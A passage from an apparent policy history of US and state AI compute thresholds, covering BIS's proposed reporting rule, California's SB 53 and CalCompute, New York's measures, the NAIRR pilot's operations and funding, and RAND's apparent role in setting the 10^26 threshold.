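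4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

BIS would learn about a large training run before it started, but it did not propose a power to refuse or delay one. It would also keep the answers confidential, whereas the task force had wanted a public registry of projects.

The proposal settled some details of counting that the order had left open. BIS would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token does. A company that counted the pair as one could have halved its reported total. For clusters, BIS excluded the gains from "sparsity", a hardware feature that skips multiplications by zero and lets chipmakers advertise a higher peak speed. It also raised the network speed in the definition to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the condition that all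 the machines be in one data centre, which would have extended the definition to clusters spread over several linked sites.

BIS left biological models for a separate survey. Its proposed rule defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centres, but without the biological threshold, no university was likely to reach the remaining ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds and that answering its questions would take all respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. BIS wrote that the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the reporting system was mainly a way to watch for models that companies had yet to build.

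BIS based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law about industry's capacity to supply the national defence, so it had to explain why the military needed the reports. It wanted to know whether American models would be reliable and secure enough for weapons makers and other defence suppliers to use, and what adversaries might do with such models. It also wanted to know how many companies had the hardware to develop them, so that the government could decide whether to "stimulate development". This last reason resembles the case for access policy, in that the government would measure compute to find and fill a shortage, but BIS was worried about a shortage in the defence industry. The reports were also confidential, so researchers could not have used them to measure the gap between companies and universities.

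The Center for Data Innovation had asked the NAIRR Task Force to give companies vouchers for compute. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. It could support public help with compute and still oppose using compute to decide who must report, because reporting requirements burden companies rather than help them.

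### After the order's revocation

BIS had not finalized its rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, the rule's entry in the AGORA law database, still described it as a proposal in November 2024.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the power to do so. BIS had also cited as authority the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegates the President's powers under the act to the Commerce Department. Officials could send companies another survey without a new law if they could connect it to the national defence.

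The pilot of the research resource continued, and in September 2026 the NSF was setting up a permanent operations centre for it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The NSF could continue the pilot without the order because Congress had already made the agency responsible for ensuring access to research infrastructure. Participation was also voluntary for companies, which probably made the pilot easier for a new administration to keep.

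### California's two bills

California lawmakers took up the threshold while BIS was still working on its rule. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* summarises it, the bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols and risk assessments, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours. A new board would have regulated these developers. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

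The same California bill would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research. The consortium would have had to report by January 2026, but only if the legislature funded it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, more specialised ones could be just as dangerous. This objection applied to the bill's thresholds and did not address whether the state should own a cluster.

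Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the 10^26 threshold and CalCompute but imposes lighter duties, without the annual audits or the new board. A developer that crosses the threshold must publish a short report on each new model when releasing it. It must also tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. Large developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

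A compute threshold applies equally to a rich company and a small one that has spent all its money on a single run. The revenue test partly fixes this weakness, but a small company above the compute threshold still has the basic duties. The legislature did not exempt universities either, although a university would need more than eight years to reach 10^26 operations on 1,000 four-GPU servers like those in the earlier examples.

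California counts compute more inclusively than BIS did, adding any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes to the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and California's duties apply. BIS included fine-tuning in its definition of training but applied its threshold to a single "training run", and did not make clear whether the two amounts would count together.

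In California, compute determines which developers have duties, but they do not have to disclose how much they use. Their reports on new models cover matters such as release dates, intended uses and restrictions, and those from the largest developers also include risk assessments. Owners of clusters do not have to report them, so state officials will not learn which companies have the hardware for large models, one of the first things BIS wanted to know.

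The legislature expects the threshold to change, so from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over tests of a model's abilities. They do less to address the objection in Newsom's veto, because any simple and verifiable measure of size would miss a small but dangerous model.

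### CalCompute

The part of SB 53 on CalCompute resembles section 5106 of the federal act of 2020. It sets up a temporary group to write a plan and dissolves the group once the plan is finished. The consortium would have 14 unpaid members:

- four from universities and national laboratories;
- four technical experts;
- three from labour organisations;
- three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists.

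The federal task force had no seats reserved for labour or consumer groups.

Its report would cover costs, sources of funding, governance, staffing, and how to choose users and projects. It would also survey the public, private and non-profit cloud computing already in California. The OECD had found that national governments lacked this kind of inventory. The legislature did not say how large CalCompute should be, in hours, chips or operations.

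California's legislature was stricter than Congress about ownership. The NAIRR Task Force could choose between public and rented machines, but CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", if possible within the University of California. Public ownership would answer the complaint about cloud companies, though the state would still depend on chip suppliers. It also makes CalCompute more expensive to start, because the state cannot begin with a small rental contract, the approach the national commission had suggested in 2020.

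The legislature gave CalCompute no role in enforcing the threshold. Developers do not have to test their models on the cluster, the consortium does not receive their reports, and the two sets of provisions are in different parts of the state's code. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed the cluster under "innovation" and the developers' duties under "transparency". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee came closest to linking the cluster to those duties when it said the cluster would support "AI research and safety testing".

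There is still a good argument for having both threshold laws and public compute. A public report contains what a company chooses to publish, and outsiders need their own compute to investigate questions the company has not asked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, told Marketplace that companies might know of serious dangers in their products without sharing them. Her group had built its own models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. Public compute would let more groups do this kind of work, but it would not let them examine a company's unreleased model, so each policy only partly makes up for the limits of the other.

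Under SB 53, developers' duties don't depend on funding for a cluster and took effect at the start of 2026, but the CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature votes money for it. The state cannot form the consortium until then, according to *What the Consortium Does* by the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group campaigning for the cluster. In May 2026 *Primary Documents*, another page on the campaign's site, recorded that the legislature had not yet provided any money. Three months later *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the entry in California's register of agency reports, listed the plan as due on 1 January 2027 and showed no filing. Unless the legislature funded the consortium in the budget it passed that summer, nobody is responsible for meeting that deadline.

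Meanwhile, about 20 of California's public community college districts and university campuses could already use AI computing through a shared fibre network, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The largest installation was at the University of California, San Diego. The community colleges wanted $21 million from the state to expand this. In late November the University of California, the preferred home for CalCompute, was considering AI computing of its own but had made no formal proposal.

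These plans would serve a different purpose from CalCompute. Colleges mostly wanted cheaper, more private chatbots, which they build by adapting models that companies have released for anyone to download. Adapting a model takes far less compute than training a new one, and it helps students and staff more than researchers who want to study how the largest models work. Even so, legislators who see campuses buying machines may find a separate state cluster less urgent.

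### New York's separate measures

New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities that shares a computing centre in Buffalo, began in 2024 with money from the state and private donors. Its machines were running before the legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. The version the legislature passed used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the federal order, combined with a training cost of more than $100 million.

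Empire AI did not depend on the RAISE Act, and New York legislators could fund university computers without agreeing about regulation. California combined the two in one law, but this has not so far helped its cluster, which has no appropriation. Empire AI has money and machines and has gone further. This compares only two states, however, and New York also had private donors ready to contribute.

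Federal policy could still affect the state thresholds. In December 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that federal law would take precedence. A federal law against state regulation of AI developers could remove the duties that begin at 10^26 operations. It would probably not affect CalCompute or Empire AI, because buying computers for a state's universities is not regulation.

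## The research resource in operation since 2024

On 24 January 2024, a few days before the deadline set by President Biden's order, the NSF opened the pilot of the research resource. Congress had not funded the pilot, so the NSF relied on agencies, companies and non-profit organisations to contribute resources they already had. Katie Antypas directed the NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which pays for research computing. In *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (2024), she counted 11 agencies and 25 outside partners at the launch.

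The pilot lends machines, data, software and expert help, but it does not fund the research itself.

### Who supplies the computing

Six publicly funded systems were available in the first round. The largest was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The others were Frontera and Lonestar6 in Texas, Delta in Illinois, Neocortex in Pittsburgh, and a set of experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory. In 2024 CSET estimated their combined peak speed at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, about the same as 5,000 H100s. This was less than 4% of the reporting threshold the October 2023 order set for a single cluster. Meta alone planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

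Even this figure overstates what researchers could use. Summit accounted for 87.5% of the speed, but it was available to the pilot only part of the time, and only for projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine. Oak Ridge planned to retire it in October 2024. Most of the systems also had users outside the pilot and were already close to full.

Newer machines have partly replaced Summit. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), a Texas Advanced Computing Center guide for applicants, listed about 1,360 H100s at five university centres. At CSET's conversion rate, those chips have about twice the combined speed of the five smaller original systems, but only a little over a quarter of the original total including Summit. They are still a gain for academics, few of whom could use an H100 when Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed them.

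Companies contribute cloud computing, specialised hardware, software and access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI let researchers use their models through an API, which is a form of the structured access that Heim and Anderljung recommended. The NSF has also funded a separate system, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets scientists examine and alter the inner workings of very large models. Companies rarely allow this through their APIs.

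The companies contribute voluntarily, so they can stop. The cloud offers from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA were paused by September 2025, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), and were still paused when Dahan spoke in January 2026. Neither presentation gives a reason. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, were still offering machines. AI Now and Data & Society had objected to paying the large cloud companies. The pilot mostly avoids such payments by accepting free services, but it cannot count on those services continuing.

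### How a project gets time

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States on a project with an AI component. They have to use their time within 12 months and make the results openly available. For an ordinary research project, the steps are:

1. The applicant submits a proposal of no more than three pages, with a calculation of the compute needed.
2. At least two reviewers read it, in a round held about once a month.
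3. A matching committee, with a representative of every supplier, assigns the project to a machine and may change the amount.
4. The pilot notifies successful applicants within three months, and getting them onto the machine takes one to three weeks more.

The published schedule was faster than the actual process. In May 2024 the pilot began accepting applications continuously, and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* said that any request received by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month.

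Teachers can request resources for a course, and companies offer to collaborate more closely on a few research projects they select. The matching committee includes the companies, so they can see what academics are planning unless an applicant requests only government-funded machines.

A newer route, for start-up projects, gives a researcher one machine for up to three months to test software and estimate costs. The pilot answers these requests within two weeks, as the task force had proposed for small requests. Start-up projects may help researchers who have never used a large computer, because reviewers expect evidence that a team can work at the scale it requests. Gelles and colleagues had warned that experienced users would be best prepared to benefit from public compute.

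Reviewers judge a project's fit with the pilot's goals, its feasibility, its need for the resources, the team's experience and the estimate of the compute required. None of these criteria covers possible harm from the finished model. The pilot has an advisory group whose subjects include ethics, but this is less than the task force's plan to judge proposals on privacy and civil rights, or Heim and Anderljung's plan to scrutinize the largest projects more closely.

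The goals have also changed. The first call prioritized safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In April 2024 Antypas said that increasing the diversity of people in AI was a national goal for the resource. By September 2025 the NSF wrote about expanding the workforce instead, and by January 2026 scientific discovery headed the list of research topics, which still included interpretability and security. These changes brought the pilot closer to the new administration's priorities, which probably helped it survive the revocation of the order that created it.

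### Hours, tokens and dollars

Applicants to the pilot request compute in whatever unit the supplier uses, which may be GPU-hours, node-hours, tokens, cloud credits or dollars. Dahan gave the example of a course for 150 students. Their weekly exercises take 16,200 hours on simple online notebooks, for which the supplier charges by the student. Their final projects need 3,000 hours on part of a large GPU on Jetstream2, a cloud system that charges 32 of its own units per hour, so the request for the projects is 96,000 units.

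The NSF can compare awards by converting them to equivalent hours on an A100, with an hour on a slower chip counting for less. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) presents the pilot's allocations by scientific field in this unit. At the A100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, an hour is about 1.1 × 10^18 operations, so the NSF could also express its totals in operations, the unit that regulators use.

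Working from outside the pilot, CSET converted the hours on the pilot's public list of projects into operations by multiplying them by the speed of each machine's nodes or GPUs. The list showed about 3.3 million hours by June 2024, which came to roughly 3.2 × 10^24 operations after CSET left out 750,000 hours that were not tied to a particular system.

That total, which assumes every chip ran at full speed, is about 3% of the order's reporting threshold for models. At 30% of that speed, it would be about 1%. CSET thought the whole amount might have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, and no single project could have received all of it.

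In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the company Voltage Park puts its contribution to the pilot at one million H100 hours. At full speed, using CSET's figure for the H100, that is about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as in all the awards CSET had counted. NSF welcomed the contribution without giving an amount.

The task force had planned for more than ten million four-GPU node-hours a year. Ten million would be 4.5 × 10^25 operations on A100s at full speed, 14 times CSET's total. CSET's total covers only the pilot's first months, so the comparison shows the gap between the pilot and the plan at the start, which may have changed since.

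### Applications and awards

The number of projects has grown steadily, but the published figures measure different things. The 2024 and early 2025 figures come from Antypas's two presentations and MeriTalk. The next comes from NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for proposals to run the resource. The last two come from NSF and from Bruch (2026), *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, an announcement by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

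| Date | Published figure |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 150 requests in the first call |
| May 2024 | 35 projects approved in the first round |
| April 2025 | More than 600 requests so far, with 350 approved projects under way |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years |

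The first round approved fewer than a quarter of the requests, and by April 2025 the share was a little under three fifths. The remaining 250 or so requests are only a rough measure of unmet demand, because some may still have been under review and a researcher can submit several. The figures also leave out people who did not apply and approved projects that received less than they asked for. If a good proposal needs more than its chosen machine has free, the staff move it to another machine and meet the need "to the extent possible", according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

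To measure unmet demand properly, the NSF would have to publish the computing hours that applicants requested, received and used. The published totals count projects, which can range from a short test to a year on hundreds of GPUs. Antypas reported that by the end of March 2025, 266 projects had used agency resources and 172 had used industry resources, with some using both. The largest computing awards involved industry and the Energy Department.

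About 1,000 people replied to an early NSF survey about the resource, and more of them wanted to apply AI to their own field than to do research on AI itself. One wrote that their university had "barely" enough compute to train the smallest models, while another was just starting to use AI and mainly needed guidance. In her lessons from the first year, Antypas reported high demand for compute but called access to trusted data a central challenge. She also suggested that the largest projects might need groups of institutions to work together.

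### Money

The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure spent $249 million on all its programmes in the 2025 fiscal year (NSF, 2026). The task force had requested about $430 million a year for the research resource alone. The pilot is only one of the office's programmes, so its federal funding has been far below the plan. The pilot's cost is hard to state because much of what it offers is time on machines that the government had already bought or that companies lend for free.

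In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* still described the resource as neither fully authorised nor funded. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, one of the suppliers, told researchers in its *PSC NAIRR FAQ* that by using the pilot they would help prepare for a "possible infusion" of the $2.6 billion in the task force's plan.

The Leadership-Class Computing Facility is the closest equivalent to the large machine in the task force's plan. The Texas Advanced Computing Center is building it for about $457 million and expects to open it in fiscal 2027. Antypas said it would have the largest supercomputing capability at an academic institution. The facility is an NSF project separate from the research resource and serves all of science, but Dan Stanzione, the centre's director, expects users of the resource to rely on the facility for their largest work.

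### The operations centre

On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center under a five-year, $35 million award. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended such a centre in July 2025.

The centre's job resembles that of the operating entity the task force proposed, but its budget is much smaller, at $7 million a year. The centre will run a single website for requests, coordinate suppliers, train users and connect data sets to the machines. It must also set up a forum of users, who will elect their own chair and board. The award pays for people and software to manage machines that others provide. The NSF does not allow the centre to spend it on the main computers that researchers use, or to run competitions to choose and fund suppliers.

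Existing teams will keep handling requests for now. The centre has a year to submit a plan for taking over allocations and user support, and two years to complete any transfer. The NSF will then review the centre's performance.

Much about the permanent resource is therefore undecided. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) pointed out in November that the award for ACCESS, the NSF's older system for sharing research computers, ends in 2027. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions and is open to research outside AI. The essay raised the questions of whether the new arrangements would still serve that research and whether they would reach institutions with few resources of their own.

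The NSF's budget is also uncertain. President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 would cut the agency by nearly 55%, to $3.96 billion, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Under the request, the NSF would give priority to AI, among other fields. Congress can reject the cut, but the operations centre's award depends on funds being available each year.

### Regional hubs and the Genesis Mission

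In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. It will support up to ten hubs, one for each state or region selected, with an average of $10 million each if all ten are funded. Universities, states, philanthropies and companies will build and run the computers, while NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training. The task force had wanted the federal government to pay for most of the shared computers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that pooling resources would provide compute at a scale "no federal program" could achieve alone, according to NSF.

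This design favours states like New York, which has already raised money for computers, over those like California, which has yet to fund CalCompute. The NSF encourages the hubs to share spare capacity through the national resource, but its announcement does not require it.

The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, the administration's largest project on AI for science, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The mission's main aim is to build a national AI platform that speeds up research. The department's laboratories are adding AI supercomputers with companies such as NVIDIA and Oracle. Critics say the mission has redirected research money towards the administration's preferred subjects.

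The pilot lets academics propose their own questions, while the Genesis Mission starts from national goals. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, who led computer science at the NSF, called the relationship between the two agencies "a work in progress". Ashley Atkins of the San Diego Supercomputer Center said the operations centre would support the mission by giving researchers more ways to access computing and data.

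Zegura also said early in 2026 that there would be computing at "the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". She wanted the agency to offer many researchers the next level down, close enough to the top that they could test an idea and then take it further. That is a lower aim than the task force's. It could still support much academic research, but it would not let academics reproduce the leading companies' models.

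### The CREATE AI Act

The pilot still has no permanent basis in law. In spring 2026 Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker reintroduced the CREATE AI Act as S. 4441, which would establish the resource by statute. The House version, H.R. 2385, had been introduced a year earlier. According to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, the resource would offer compute, structured access to models, data, training, and test facilities developed with NIST.

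Heinrich had co-sponsored the 2020 bill for the task force. Technology companies are still among the supporters, this time through trade groups such as the Information Technology Industry Council. Booker argued for the bill by saying that a few large companies should not shape AI research alone.

An earlier version had passed the Senate Commerce Committee without becoming law. The House Science Committee produced its revised text in June 2026, but neither bill appears to have moved between October and early December. If Congress does not pass one before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau and colleagues also reported a push to put stricter chip export controls into the year-end defence bill, the type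 of law that had included section 5106. Even if the CREATE AI Act passed, Congress would have to fund the resource separately.

### The pilot's data and the regulators

The pilot publishes more about its users' compute than most companies publish about their own. For each project, its website names the leader, describes the research, and lists the resources received. CSET used this information to estimate the total operations awarded. But awarded hours can differ from used hours, and neither shows how large any single training run was. The list also doesn't show how efficiently the chips ran, what number format a project used, or how much compute a researcher added from elsewhere.

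The operations centre may not fill these gaps. The NSF's examples of what the centre could measure include the number of users, the states they come from, the start-ups they found, and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge the resource. The examples do not include total compute, but the list is open-ended and the pilot's existing teams already report on operations.

No regulator appears to have used the pilot's data. President Biden set the federal compute thresholds three months before the pilot opened, and California and New York kept the main one. The data would also have been a poor basis for that threshold, because the pilot's users work far below it.

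Projects could reach only the lower threshold, which applied to biological models. At 30% of peak speed, a project would need about 123,000 H100 hours to cross it, roughly an eighth of Voltage Park's contribution. The NSF could have looked for such a project in its records of hours and research topics, but the October 2023 order did not direct it to.

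## What the reporting thresholds took from the access debate and what came from other sources

President Biden's decision to put the research resource and the reporting thresholds in the same order does not show that one shaped the other. If the thresholds grew out of the debate about access to compute, they would probably use definitions copied from the 2020 act or the task force's plan, or figures that match the planners' estimates. There might also be documents showing that someone who had worked on sharing compute brought an idea from that work into the reporting rules. An account by one of the drafters would be stronger evidence than any of these.

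A similarity between the reporting thresholds and the access debate is weak evidence of borrowing if the drafters could have found the same thing elsewhere. The main example is the unit, the number of operations used in training. OpenAI published counts of these operations in 2018, and both supporters of university computing and the national commission cited them, but anyone who wanted a threshold in 2023 could have taken the unit directly from OpenAI. A feature found only in the access debate would be stronger evidence.

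### Shared words

The clearest borrowing is the definition of "artificial intelligence", which President Biden's order takes from the National AI Initiative Act, the part of the 2020 defence law that also created the task force. But any federal drafter in 2023 would have looked for the current definition in statute, and this one has nothing to do with computing power. Congress left "compute resources" undefined in the act, so the order could not borrow a definition of compute from it.

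The NAIRR Task Force distinguished between capacity, for many users, and capability, for very large jobs. The order uses "computing capacity" to mean a cluster's peak speed in operations per second, which is closer to what the task force called capability. A drafter who worked from the plan would probably have kept the distinction.

The term "dual-use foundation model" combines two older terms. Researchers at Stanford introduced "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their research centre was part of Stanford HAI, the institute that had led the campaign for a research cloud. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, licenses these goods.

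The institute that campaigned for shared compute supplied part of the thresholds' vocabulary, including "foundation model," which California's legislators used again in SB 53. But the term describes models and came from Stanford's research on them. By 2023 people throughout the field were using it, including many who had never taken part in the access debate.

### Numbers that answer different questions

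The task force based its budget on the recent costs of computing, data, training and software, on estimates of how much researchers were using, and on expected growth in the number of researchers. Of the $2.6 billion it requested, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources themselves, with a new investment of $750 million every two years. These figures reflect the demand for computing and its cost. To choose a reporting threshold, an official instead needs to know how much compute went into the largest existing models, and must decide how far above or below that amount to set it.

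The reporting threshold was also far above the scale of the planned national resource. The task force planned for more than ten million node-hours a year. Using the earlier conversion for A100 chips at 30% of peak, ten million node-hours yield about 1.35 × 10^25 operations, so the whole resource would have needed more than seven years to reach the 10^26 operations at which a company had to report. NSCAI's chapter on research infrastructure gave its figures in dollars and had no measure of compute that a drafter could have reused.

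The public consultation came closer to the 2023 thresholds. Heim and Anderljung's tiers of scrutiny and the compute accounting that Sheehan and his colleagues proposed have the thresholds' main features, and both predate the order by more than a year.

Heim and Anderljung's thresholds would have been lower than the compute used to train the most advanced models, whereas the order's general threshold was several times higher than the compute used in the largest known training run. The task force also left the idea out of its final plan, so if the two proposals reached the order's drafters, they did so some other way.

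### The figure of 10^26 before the order

In the spring and summer of 2023, the RAND Corporation presented Congress with a proposal much closer to the order's reporting rules. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department. Its president at the time, Jason Matheny, was a former member of the national commission.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on 19 April, recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and suggested a size threshold for each. In June, Matheny repeated the proposal to the House Science Committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with a different figure for training runs. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified to another Senate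 subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before the order. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), went beyond reporting and proposed security rules and independent assessments for the largest models.

| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | Order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10,000 advanced chips | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second |
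| Training runs | Over 10^27 "bit operations" | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Trained models | Over 100 billion parameters | Over 100 billion parameters | No figure | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| Main duty | Report to the government | Report to the government | Report clusters, secure models, submit to assessment | Report to the government |

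Matheny proposed the same unit as the order, the same law, the same kinds of thing to report and, from June, the same threshold for training runs. Nothing in the access debate matches the order on so many points.

Matheny did not explain why the figure changed between April and June. The unit may have changed more than the intended threshold. If "bit operations" means operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, 10^27 of them are about 6 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 1.25 × 10^26 with 8-bit ones. Both round to 10^26. But engineers also use the term for logical steps on single bits, and one 16-bit multiplication takes a couple of hundred of those. In that sense, the April threshold was much lower than the June one, and GPT-4 was probably above it.

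Matheny offered his figures only as examples, and they don't fit together well. A cluster of 1,000 A100s running at 30% of peak would need about 34 years to perform 10^26 operations, so his cluster threshold would have covered many machines too slow for a reportable training run. Even Alstott's 10,000 chips, if they were A100s, would have needed more than three years. The order's two thresholds fit together, since a cluster at the limit could finish a reportable run in little more than a month. Somebody seems to have changed the cluster figure before the President signed the order, and kept the figure for training runs.

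Matheny and Alstott based their arguments on security. Alstott said that AI could help small groups or even individuals carry out biological attacks, and that nobody could stop a model from spreading once its developer published it online. He argued that officials therefore needed to see the whole process, starting with the "large concentrations of AI hardware" on which companies train their models. Neither suggested that the reports might help the government find out who lacked compute.

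### RAND's part in the drafting

In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to ask how RAND had helped write the order. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny had acknowledged, days before President Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Cruz also cited a Politico report that RAND's senior information scientist and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the thresholds. Alstott had used that job title in his testimony. A RAND spokesperson gave a narrower account, saying the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

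In this partisan letter, Cruz described the order as an attempt to control speech and accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media. He exaggerated when he wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to hold back unsafe ones, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. President Biden only required companies to report the results of their own tests, and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release.

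Cruz and the RAND spokesperson agree that RAND advised the White House on the order, but differ over how much. Their agreement and the testimony make RAND the best-documented source for the reporting thresholds. The evidence doesn't show who first suggested 10^26, because RAND's staff could have taken the number from somebody else, and White House officials could have been discussing it before Matheny mentioned it in June.

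### Five people who took part in both debates

RAND's role might still connect the thresholds to the access debate, because Matheny had served on the commission that recommended the research resource. At the April hearing, Senator Joe Manchin introduced him as a member of the commission and praised its work, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, later co-sponsored the CREATE AI Act to make the research resource permanent.

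Matheny's 2023 recommendations drew on only one side of the commission's work. In April he put the reporting proposal directly after a call for strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He did not ask for shared computing at either hearing, though the June one would have suited the topic, since the House Science Committee oversees the NSF and he was already recommending more money for safety research. He suggested research prizes, which he thought would attract small businesses and other newcomers, but prizes for results would not give them computing to work with.

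Matheny had also worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, partly in OSTP, which was running the task force with the NSF. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows, from documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that he hired Ben Buchanan there. Buchanan came from CSET, which Matheny had founded, and Semafor later called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the restrictions on chip exports. This is evidence of a path from the commission and CSET to the chip rules, but not from the research resource to the reporting thresholds. The hiring also took place more than a year before the order.

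According to the article, donors and think tanks often support people who already agree with them, so such ties don't prove that anyone was following instructions. For example, CSET's 2022 survey of researchers gave policymakers reasons to spend on people before compute, while its former staff in government were working on rules that treated compute as decisive.

Jack Clark has the longest record of arguing for both access and measurement. He helped with OpenAI's 2018 analysis and later co-founded Anthropic. In 2021 he and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own ability to measure what AI systems can do. Anthropic cited the paper that year in its case for monitoring progress through the public resource. Two years later it applied the same idea to private companies, proposing that developers register their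 large training runs.

The link between Anthropic's proposals and the order is weaker. Cruz cited Matheny's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, as a sign of the company's influence. The seat shows that Matheny had ties to Anthropic, but RAND's testimony and Anthropic's proposal could equally have drawn on research on regulation that both organisations were reading. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) discussed the thresholds five months after the order and warned that developers above them would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". By then the number was law, so the essay doesn't help establish who chose it.

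Lennart Heim worked on more parts of the subject than anyone else. He co-wrote Epoch AI's study of compute trends, contributed to the OECD's blueprint for national compute, and proposed tiers of scrutiny for the research resource in 2022. In his reply to the task force, he made the fullest case for a compute threshold in the access debate. No published document appears to show that he helped draft the order.

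Yonadav Shavit also replied to the task force in 2022, but about the cost of hiring people to rate and correct a model's answers. His March 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, addressed a different subject, how governments could check that companies were obeying rules on large training runs. In his scheme, chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the records with the developer's account of the run. Matheny's April testimony included a related idea, controls built into chips to stop people from training large models without safeguards.

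Lynne Parker had the most direct authority over the access plan. She co-chaired the task force for the White House until she left the government in August 2022, fourteen months before the order. She was in office for most of the task force's existence and while the government prepared the chip rules, but not when the White House drafted the thresholds. Of the five, she is therefore the least likely to have connected the access plan to them.

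### Decades of limits on computer speed

Governments restricted computers based on their speed long before training runs became a concern. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited sales of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc. From 1991, US rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries, including China and Russia.

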